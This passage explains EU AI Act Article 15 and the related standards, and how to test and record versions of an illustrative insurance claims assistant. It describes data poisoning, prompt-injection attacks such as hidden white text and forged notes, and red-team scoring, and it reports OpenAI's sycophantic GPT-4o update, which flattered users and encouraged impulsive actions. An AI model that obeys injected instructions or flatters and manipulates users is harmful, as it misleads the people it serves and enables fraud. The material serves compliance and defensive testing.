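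The amendment appears to have left the substance of Article 15 unchanged. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as new deadlines, clearer powers for supervisors and additional mechanisms to help implement the rules. Because this is a summary, a company that depends on the exact wording should check the amended Act. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text.

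Fewer products may now have to meet the article in full. According to the preamble, the new definition of a safety component excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. The Commission can also limit particular requirements for products that already face equivalent ones under other EU product laws.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the original text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle.

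Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act leaves "consistent" undefined. It could mean that the assistant makes the same decision when it reads the same claim twice, or that its accuracy in July stays close to its accuracy in January. An assistant that misjudges summer storm claims in the same way every time is consistent in the first sense but might not be in the second, because its monthly accuracy might fall from 92% to 85% (illustrative figures). Consistent cybersecurity is harder still, because attackers keep finding new methods. An unchanged system can become easier to attack, so the provider may have to change it to keep it equally secure.

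Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It doesn't name cybersecurity, though "any other relevant performance metrics" could include it. A fixed benchmark would be a poor measure of security in any case, as the short life of the ART benchmark showed.

Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it. The Act doesn't prescribe a metric, and Nolte and colleagues treat the choice as a problem in its own right. In the earlier fraud example, an assistant that never flagged anything was right about 98% of claims. Its provider could truthfully declare that figure, so a buyer would need to ask for recall as well. (Article 13 extends the instructions to robustness and cybersecurity, which the next section covers.)

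Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. It specifically mentions interaction with people and with other systems, so it covers both a customer's garbled form and a policy database that times out. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans as solutions. For the assistant, a second copy of the database would be a backup, and a rule that refers the claim when the lookup fails would be a fail-safe plan.

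The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after their release. If the assistant learns from its own past decisions and wrongly approves a few claims for slow leaks, it may approve more of them later. An accuracy test that uses the assistant's old decisions as the right answers would miss this, because those answers would change along with the assistant. The provider can keep a fixed set of claims judged by handlers and check the assistant against it after each round of learning.

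Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

| Named in paragraph 5 | Meaning | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data | Someone adds false claims in which one firm's invoices always get approved |
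| Model poisoning | Manipulation of ready-made parts used in training | An intruder alters the model before the insurer trains it further |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | A subtly altered photo hides old water damage |
| Confidentiality attacks | Attempts to extract secret information | A stranger obtains a customer's details |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model itself | The model obeys instructions that it finds in a report |

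Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the white text in the kitchen claim is clearly an input designed to cause a mistake. "Model flaws" is an odd entry because a flaw is a weakness rather than an attack, and can do harm without an attacker.

The phrase "third parties" may also exclude insiders, such as an employee who tampers with the training data, even though data poisoning is on the list. The insurer's threat model should keep its entry for employees under either reading.

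### Accident, attack and two kinds of resilience

Nolte and colleagues find that Article 15 separates robustness (paragraph 4) from cybersecurity (paragraph 5) by intent. This conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under which a cyber threat can be any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt a computer system. An accidental crash of a policy database is therefore a cybersecurity matter under the 2019 Act but a robustness matter under their reading of Article 15.

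The conflict could matter in practice because, under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. The provider must still demonstrate robustness separately under Article 15(4), but might wrongly assume that a certificate covering outages as well as attacks is enough.

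Nolte and colleagues also note that paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents, while paragraph 5 requires them simply to be "resilient" against attackers. Read literally, paragraph 4 requires the greatest possible effort but allows for some faults getting through, whereas under paragraph 5 systems must actually withstand attacks.

Neither reading works well on its own, because a provider can nearly always add another backup, which leaves "as possible" without a clear limit, and no amount of testing can prove that a system resists every attack. The rest of the article qualifies both demands. Paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate" level of each property, and paragraph 5 lets security measures depend on the circumstances and risks. An insurer could therefore reasonably spend more on protecting payments than on a tool that sorts incoming mail.

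### Who decides what is good enough

The AI Act sets no acceptable level for accuracy, robustness ratio or attack success rate. A single figure would suit few systems. An 8% error rate may be tolerable when a person can correct the mistakes, but would be alarming in a system that stops a saw when someone's hand gets too close.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. For the claims assistant, illustrative thresholds are at least 90% accuracy, no payments in 500 runs with a failed policy lookup, and no forbidden payments in 3,000 attack attempts. Setting thresholds in advance prevents a team from choosing ones that its results already meet.

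The provider should also decide before the test whether only the score or the whole 95% interval must be above the threshold. In the earlier example, the assistant scored 92%, with an interval from roughly 90 to 94%. If the threshold were 91%, the assistant would pass on its score but fail if the whole interval had to be above 91%.

This flexibility makes systems harder to compare, since two providers can set different thresholds for the same job. A provider also can't be sure that an authority will later agree with its judgment.

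### The draft standard on cybersecurity

European standards are supposed to reduce this uncertainty. Companies don't have to use them, but once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), is the furthest along of the draft standards for Article 15. It comes from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies. The public in Lithuania could comment on it from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the national catalogue entry (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026).

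The free sample contains the table of contents, introduction and definitions. Under the draft, the provider first describes the system and its circumstances, then identifies weaknesses, threats and risks. For each of the five items in paragraph 5, the draft then sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, closely following the Act's wording.

The chapter on testing has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team tests, in which people play the attacker. Another heading, "Attacker knowledge assumptions", corresponds to part of a threat model. The chapter also covers when in the lifecycle to test and what counts as acceptable. The sample shows only the headings for these topics, so it is unclear whether the acceptance criteria include numbers.

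The draft goes further than the Act on prompt injection. It defines an adversarial example as a typical input with a small change, which doesn't fit a paragraph of hidden instructions, but it defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. It also has a section on threats to generative AI, which produces text or images.

The draft uses the softer meaning of "resilient". Its introduction states that cybersecurity risks cannot all be eliminated, and the draft allows a provider to replace an unavailable technique with another if the provider justifies the choice. It also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so an insurer could follow the whole draft and still protect its policy database with an easily guessed password.

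CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary way to save time. If the consultation on a draft has a positive result, the two bodies can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version, so any mistakes in the draft could survive into the first edition.

### Which draft covers accuracy and robustness

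Official catalogues disagree about whether one standard covers both accuracy and robustness. The original plan put them together in a draft called prEN 18229-2, Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2025 entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, describes Part 2 this way, as do ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from the Serbian institute, and a robustness guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

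Newer entries divide the series differently. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, an overview that Luxembourg published in July 2026, lists Part 2 as transparency and has no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN then opened projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from an EU-funded project that tracks standards, also lists accuracy as Part 4.

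prEN 18229-4 now appears to cover accuracy, prEN 18229-5 robustness and prEN 18229-2 transparency. The confusion persists partly because DIN has a newer entry for Part 2 with the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency. Readers who need help with fault injection probably won't find it in Part 2.

The change also affects timing, because the projects for accuracy and robustness began less than 16 months before Article 15 first applies. The committee may be able to reuse material from the old Part 2, but providers that need a year to test a system can't wait for the final text.

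The standards may still be quite general when they arrive. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that the right robustness test depends on the system's use, data and model, and that the planned standards lack this detail because they cover all sectors at once. It proposes layered standards that account for these differences. A standard for all sectors might, for example, require a provider to test its system on damaged input, but it is unlikely to specify how many blurred reports from plumbers an insurer should try.

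### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software that companies place on the market. It covers both conventional weaknesses and those specific to AI. A manufacturer may not release a product with known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and must deal with new ones after the sale.

Under Article 12 of that Act, a high-risk AI system that is also such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies two conditions. The product and the manufacturer's procedures must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A software company therefore can't ignore data poisoning just because its passwords and updates are in order. Article 12 doesn't cover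 accuracy or robustness.

As adopted, the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act first applies. A company that sells a high-risk system as software may have to prepare for both at once. An insurer that builds a system only for its own use doesn't place a product on the market, so it normally couldn't rely on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

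prEN 18282 also borrows its definition of cybersecurity risk from the Cyber Resilience Act, combining the size of a loss or disruption with its probability. For deliberate attacks that probability is hard to estimate, so an insurer might do better to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make and how much one success would cost.

### How NIST and ISO/IEC divide the same ground

Frameworks from outside the EU use many of the same terms but group them differently. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, puts accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable" and attacks under "secure and resilient". But resilience also includes withstanding unexpected events and failing safely, so a database outage could belong under either heading.

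ISO/IEC 25059 is a general quality model for AI systems from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev*, the model is meant to give people consistent terms for specifying and measuring quality. The 2023 edition, which is under revision, includes robustness in reliability and treats security separately. However, its account of robustness covers adversarial data, which Article 15 puts under cybersecurity.

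| | Correct results in normal use | Accidental faults | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Accuracy | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| NIST framework | Valid and reliable | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient | Secure and resilient |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Functional correctness | Robustness | Robustness; security |

Another ISO/IEC series, 24029, covers measuring the robustness of neural networks, which include language models. ISO/IEC is preparing a part on statistical methods. The series doesn't cover the tools and software around the network.

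An insurer cannot compare a certificate or test report directly with Article 15, because the two may use the same terms differently. For instance, a supplier's "robustness" score under ISO/IEC 25059 may combine accidents with attacks, so the insurer would need a separate result for each.

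## What a test record for each version should contain

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A test record links each result to its version, so the insurer can compare its claims assistant before and after a change and later find out why it released a version that went wrong.

### What makes a new version

A version is one fixed combination of model, prompt, data, tools, settings and safeguards. Changing any of them creates a new version, even if nobody gives it a new number:

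| Part | Example of a change to the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the language model with a newer one |
| Prompt | Someone adds an instruction to trust plumbers' reports |
| Retrieved data | New policy wordings enter the database |
| Tool interface | The database starts returning "none" where it used to return an empty list |
| Settings | The time-out for lookups goes from 30 seconds to 10 |
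| Safeguards | The review limit goes from €1,000 to €1,500 |

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) groups changes similarly and adds organisational changes, such as a new arrangement for human review. The paper comes from a research centre on regulation, with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. Organisational changes belong in the record too, because a handler who now gets three times as many referrals may read each one less carefully.

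Retrieved data is the hardest part to hold constant. Customers buy and cancel policies every day, so treating each database change as a new version would create hundreds of versions a day. A workable rule is to create a new version only when material that affects many claims changes, such as policy wordings, and to record the date of everything else. Data can also become wrong if nobody updates it. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed.

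The insurer should also record the versions of any outside systems that feed the assistant, because changes to them can affect its results. CERRE describes an invented hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's supplier updates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients but shifts the scores. The alarms may then get worse, even though the alarm system itself has not changed.

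### A supplier's change that its tests missed

A supplier can change a system without its customers knowing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the Claude models made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. An earlier workaround had been hiding its cause, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

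Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups of users first. Its evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation at first, and the company didn't start investigating until late August. It finished rolling out the fixes for the first bug on 18 September.

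An insurer would probably have missed the problem too. If the assistant had been 10 percentage points less accurate on misrouted claims (an illustrative figure), its overall accuracy would have fallen by only 1.6 points even in the worst hour, which is within the margin of error of a test on 1,000 claims.

The bugs' effects also depended on which service customers used to reach the model. On Amazon's cloud service, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, and the second bug didn't affect other companies' platforms at all. Staying on one version of the model wouldn't have protected anyone, because the bugs were in the infrastructure. The record should therefore name the service that runs the model as well as the model.

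Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change the company made to Claude Code, its programming tool, on 16 April 2026. After several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, it added a line to the tool's standing instructions that limited the length of the model's messages. The company later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

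Two other changes had already made the tool worse. In one, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. The other introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and few tests leave a session idle that long. None of the three changes affected customers who called the models directly. A company that buys a finished assistant is more exposed, because the supplier also controls its prompt and settings.

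The insurer can protect itself by running a fixed set of claims every week, even when it knows of no change. A hundred claims would reveal a large drop in accuracy, but not a drop of 1.6 points. Simple checks on live output can catch other faults, such as unexpected characters, which Anthropic now tests for before it deploys a change.

Contracts can help as well. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or tool in it must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't specifically mention notice of changes, but this agreement is an obvious place to ask for it. (The duty doesn't cover suppliers of free, open-source tools, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model.)

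### The fields, and which ones the law requires

For high-risk systems, EU law requires two documents that overlap with a test record. The first is technical documentation for the authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents. The second is a set of instructions for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the Commission's *Article 13* lists what these must include. Both lists are useful checklists for the claims assistant.

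In this table, "in part" means that the law requires something related but less specific, and "good practice" means that neither document names the field:

| Test | Field | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All | Version, and how it differs from the last one | Annex IV |
| All | Exact components, including suppliers' | Annex IV |
| All | Date and tester | Annex IV |
| All | Test environment | Annex IV, in part |
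| All | Raw results | Annex IV |
| All | Thresholds set beforehand | Article 9 |
| All | Known failures and limits | Annex IV and Article 13 |
| All | Release decision, and who made it | Good practice |
| Accuracy | Source of the data | Annex IV |
| Accuracy | Metric | Annex IV and Article 13 |
| Accuracy | 95% interval | Good practice |
| Accuracy | Results for particular groups | Annex IV; Article 13 where appropriate |
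| Robustness | Input cases | Annex IV, in part |
| Robustness | Fault profile | Good practice |
| Robustness | Acceptable behaviour | Good practice |
| Robustness | Scores with and without stress | Annex IV and Article 13, in part |
| Security | Threat model | Good practice |
| Security | Number of attempts and attacker's effort | Good practice |
| Security | Defences on or off | Annex IV, in part |
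| Security | Successful attacks | Article 13, in part |
| Security | Expiry date | Good practice |

The security fields have the weakest legal basis. Annex IV explicitly requires metrics for accuracy and robustness, but for cybersecurity it explicitly requires only the measures the provider has put in place. It does require all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so a provider that runs an attack test has to include the report. Article 13 requires the provider to state the level of cybersecurity it has tested and the deployer can expect, along with any known circumstances that might affect it. A provider can hardly state that level meaningfully without describing the attacker.

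Some fields need more detail than their names suggest. "Exact components" should include the full text of the prompt, since no one can reconstruct it a year later from a label such as "claims prompt, final". "Raw results" should include the outcome of every case, because totals don't show which claims a new version started getting right or wrong. The security result needs an expiry date because attackers improve even if the assistant stays the same.

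The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", provide the contents of Annex IV on a simplified form that the Commission has to create. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's supervisor, covers what the documentation should contain and how to keep it.

### Recording the doubts as well as the decision

A record of who approved a release is more useful if it includes the objections. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic (too eager to please). As well as flattering users, it fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

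According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations before release generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions, released the update, and began withdrawing it three days later.

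The company has since committed to blocking a release over a vague feeling that something is wrong, even when the metrics look good. That could delay some good updates, because such feelings will often be mistaken. For an insurer, a less disruptive first step is to write the doubt down and have someone design a test for it before the release.

OpenAI also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial caused the damage when combined. A team that combines three separately tested changes therefore has a new version to test, and it can't compile that version's test record from the three earlier results.

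### Two versions of the claims assistant

Suppose that the only change in version 2 of the assistant is the instruction, mentioned earlier, to trust plumbers' reports. The main results might look like this (all entries are illustrative):

| | Threshold | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 claims | Whole 95% interval above 90% | 920 (90.3–93.7%) | 935 (92.0–95.0%) |
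| Correct decisions on the 200 claims used for the robustness tests, without faults | None | 184 | 187 |
| Malformed inputs handled acceptably, of 200 | At least 150 | 160 | 162 |
| Dependency faults handled acceptably, of 200 | At least 160 | 170 | 168 |
| Attack scenarios with at least one success, of 200 | At most 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Successful attack attempts, of 2,000 | None | 7 | 64 |
| Attackers | Customer's access, two testers, five days | As planned | As planned |
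| Defences | Text filter on, payment limits off | As planned | As planned |
| Security result expires after | | Six months | Not applicable |
| Decision | | Released by the head of claims | Rejected by the head of claims |

"None" means the insurer set no threshold for that row. The insurer switched off the payment limits to measure how well the assistant itself resists manipulation, and it tests the limits separately.

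### Forty-five claims fixed and thirty broken

Version 2 got 15 more claims right than version 1. Because both versions processed the same 1,000 claims, the tester can see what lies behind that difference:

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 890 | 30 |
| Version 1 wrong | 45 | 35 |

The new version fixed 45 claims and broke 30. The other 925 don't help to decide which version is better, because both got them right or both got them wrong. If the new instruction made no real difference, each of the 75 changed claims would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

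**McNemar statistic** = (fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (45 − 30)² / 75 = 3.0

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.08. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.2 to +3.2 percentage points. Version 2 is probably more accurate, but it could be no better.

The totals alone don't show how many claims version 2 fixed and how many it broke. If it had fixed 15 and broken none, its score would also have been 935, but the statistic would have been 15 and the *p*-value about 0.0001. If the true gain is 1.5 points and about 7.5% of claims are either fixed or broken, the insurer would need roughly 2,600 claims for an 80% chance of a *p*-value below 0.05.

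Some of the 30 broken claims may not be real regressions, since a language model can decide the same claim differently on two runs. The tester can run each claim whose decision changed ten times on each version. A drop from ten correct decisions to none is a regression, while a drop from six to five probably isn't.

Counts of fixed and broken claims also leave out the cost of each error. Suppose the 45 fixed claims were needless referrals, which cost €25 each, and the 30 broken ones are now wrong payments of €2,400 each. Version 2 would save €1,125 on the first group and lose €72,000 on the second, so its higher accuracy score would come with a net loss of about €71,000 per 1,000 claims.

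The security result is much clearer. The number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 4 to 18. The table doesn't show whether the original four are among the 18, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If they are, version 2 has 14 new weak scenarios and fixes none of the old ones, which gives a statistic of 14. In the least clear case, attacks now fail in all four and succeed in 18 others, which gives (18 − 4)² / 22 = 8.9 and a *p*-value of about 0.003.

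The testers attacked version 1 first, so version 2 may have done worse only because they had become better at attacking. To check, they can repeat the attacks that worked on version 2 against version 1. If most of them fail, the new instruction is probably the cause. The 14 or more new successes may also share a single trick, such as a forged note from a plumber. The formula would then overstate the evidence, because it treats the scenarios as independent. The insurer would still have a good reason to reject version 2, because fraudsters could reuse the trick.

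In the robustness tests, version 2 had two more acceptable results than version 1 with malformed input and two fewer with dependency faults, differences that could easily be due to chance. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents after changes, defines three test outcomes: pass, fail and inconclusive. "Inconclusive" suits the comparison of robustness between the two versions. Both pass the fixed thresholds, but the tester should still read the dependency-fault cases that version 2 newly fails, because even one of them could be a payment made without a policy.

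### Separate thresholds instead of an average

If the insurer had added up all the cases in the four main tests, the combined score would have favoured version 2 by one case, although attacks succeeded against it in more than four times as many scenarios as against version 1. Counting an attack scenario as passed if no attack succeeded, version 1 passed 920 + 160 + 170 + 196 = 1,446 of 1,600 cases, and version 2 passed 935 + 162 + 168 + 182 = 1,447.

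Averaging the four percentages instead gives 88.8% for version 1 and 87.4% for version 2, so the ranking depends on the weights, and no choice of weights is obviously right. A fraudster will use the weakness regardless of how many ordinary claims the assistant handles well, so extra accuracy doesn't compensate for it. With separate thresholds, version 2 fails because 18 is above the limit of 6, and nobody has to decide how many correct claims one successful attack is worth.

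A fixed threshold can miss a gradual decline, however. If the insurer accepts any version with at least 160 acceptable results under dependency faults, the score could fall from 170 to 160 over several releases and every version would still pass. A second rule can limit how far a version may fall below its predecessor, but it isn't enough by itself either, because a permitted loss of two cases per version can add up to 20 over ten versions.

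More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If a good version has a 5% chance of failing each of four independent tests through bad luck, it has about a 19% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). The insurer should decide beforehand what happens after a narrow failure or an inconclusive result. It might accept an inconclusive gain in accuracy but require more runs if it is unclear whether the assistant pays claims during a database outage. Without such a rule, a team under pressure may repeat a failed test until it passes.

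### Which tests to repeat

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains this as a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Whether a new model from a supplier qualifies depends partly on what the provider planned for at the start. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

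CERRE also points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This works well for a machine with separate parts, but it is harder to apply to a language model. Anthropic's instruction about message length had nothing to do with programming skill, yet it made the model's code worse. The insurer should therefore assume that a new prompt can affect everything, and save its shortcuts for changes to ordinary software:

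| Change | Accuracy | Malformed input | Dependency faults | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | All | All | All | Saved and new |
| New prompt | All | All | All | Saved and new |
| New policy wordings | Claims under those policies | None | None | Saved |
| New database interface | Sample | Sample | All database faults | Those that use the database |
| Shorter time-out for lookups | Sample | Very large files | Slow and missing replies | Files meant to cause a time-out |
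| Stricter text filter | All | All | None | Saved and new |
| No known change | 100 claims a week | None | None | Saved, once a month |

The stricter filter needs a full accuracy test because it might block honest claims. These rules are examples, and the insurer should revise them whenever a regression appears in a test that the table would have skipped.

Annex IV and Article 13 also both have an entry for changes that the provider has determined in advance. For a system that will switch to a new model every few months, that entry could describe the tests each new model has to pass and the thresholds for passing.

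### What the reruns cost

Most of the cost comes from people. Suppose one run of the assistant costs €0.50 and a security tester costs €1,000 a day (illustrative figures). Running the 1,000 ordinary claims, 400 robustness cases and 2,000 saved attack attempts costs €1,700, and the insurer can reuse the handlers' earlier judgements as the right answers. Hiring two testers to look for new attacks for five days costs €10,000. The insurer can therefore afford to repeat the saved tests after every change to the prompt, but may want to combine several changes before it pays for new attacks.

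Published estimates of what test runs cost vary widely. Bhardwaj calculates that a tester needs about 100 runs of a scenario to have a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point drop in its success rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing 50 scenarios would therefore take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 a run. But Bhardwaj's own experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run. The high estimate applies to complex agents on the most expensive models, so a team should measure what its own runs cost before deciding it can't afford them.

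A sequential test can also reduce the number of runs. The tester checks the evidence as results arrive and stops once it is strong enough either way. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78%. The stopping rule has to allow for the repeated checks, because checking an ordinary *p*-value after every run and stopping when it drops below 0.05 produces far too many false alarms.

Running only some of the cases also saves money. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways to choose cases, using ten public tests of agents. One method groups tasks by features such as type and length and takes some from each group. With GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it selected 100 of the 500 tasks, cut the cost from $225 to $47 and came within 0.8 percentage points of the full score. That is good enough for a rough check, but the error is more than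 half of the 1.5-point gain that the insurer wants to measure.

Different ways of selecting tasks worked best for estimating a score and for finding failures. When another language model picked the tasks that looked hardest, the agent failed 53.0% of them, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. A team looking for bugs would find nearly twice as many from the same number of tasks, but if it treated the result as an accuracy score, it would report 47% when the random sample suggests about 73%. The record should therefore state how the tester chose the cases.

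If the insurer tests on the same claims for years, the team will gradually adjust the prompt to suit them. The insurer can replace a fifth of the claims every few months, but it then has to run the old version on the new claims too, or it will have no paired results for them.

### What to publish

The full record shouldn't be public, because it contains customers' claims and working attacks. Publishing the test claims could also put the answers into the training data of future models. But Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell deployers about the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that this information should be easy to understand and free of misleading statements.

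Most of what a buyer needs is of little use to an attacker. The insurer could publish, for example, "In May 2026, two testers with a customer's access spent five days attacking version 1 and succeeded in 4 of 200 scenarios with payment limits switched off." A fraudster would learn from this that attacks are possible, which is already well known. If the insurer published a shorter claim, such as "resists 98% of attacks", the buyer would learn less and the fraudster would learn just as much.

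The insurer should keep the wording of successful attacks from the public at least until a fix works, because anyone can copy it. Even then, the same text may succeed against other companies' systems. The insurer should share the wording with the model's supplier, who may be able to fix the weakness for everyone. It should also keep exact limits private, such as the €1,000 limit for review, because claimants could ask for slightly less.

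Deployers may need more detail than the public does. If the assistant sometimes approves claims when a lookup times out, a company that uses it has to know this to add its own check. But publishing the fault would show claimants that they could exploit it by attaching very large files. The provider can describe the fault to deployers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the overall robustness score until it fixes the fault.
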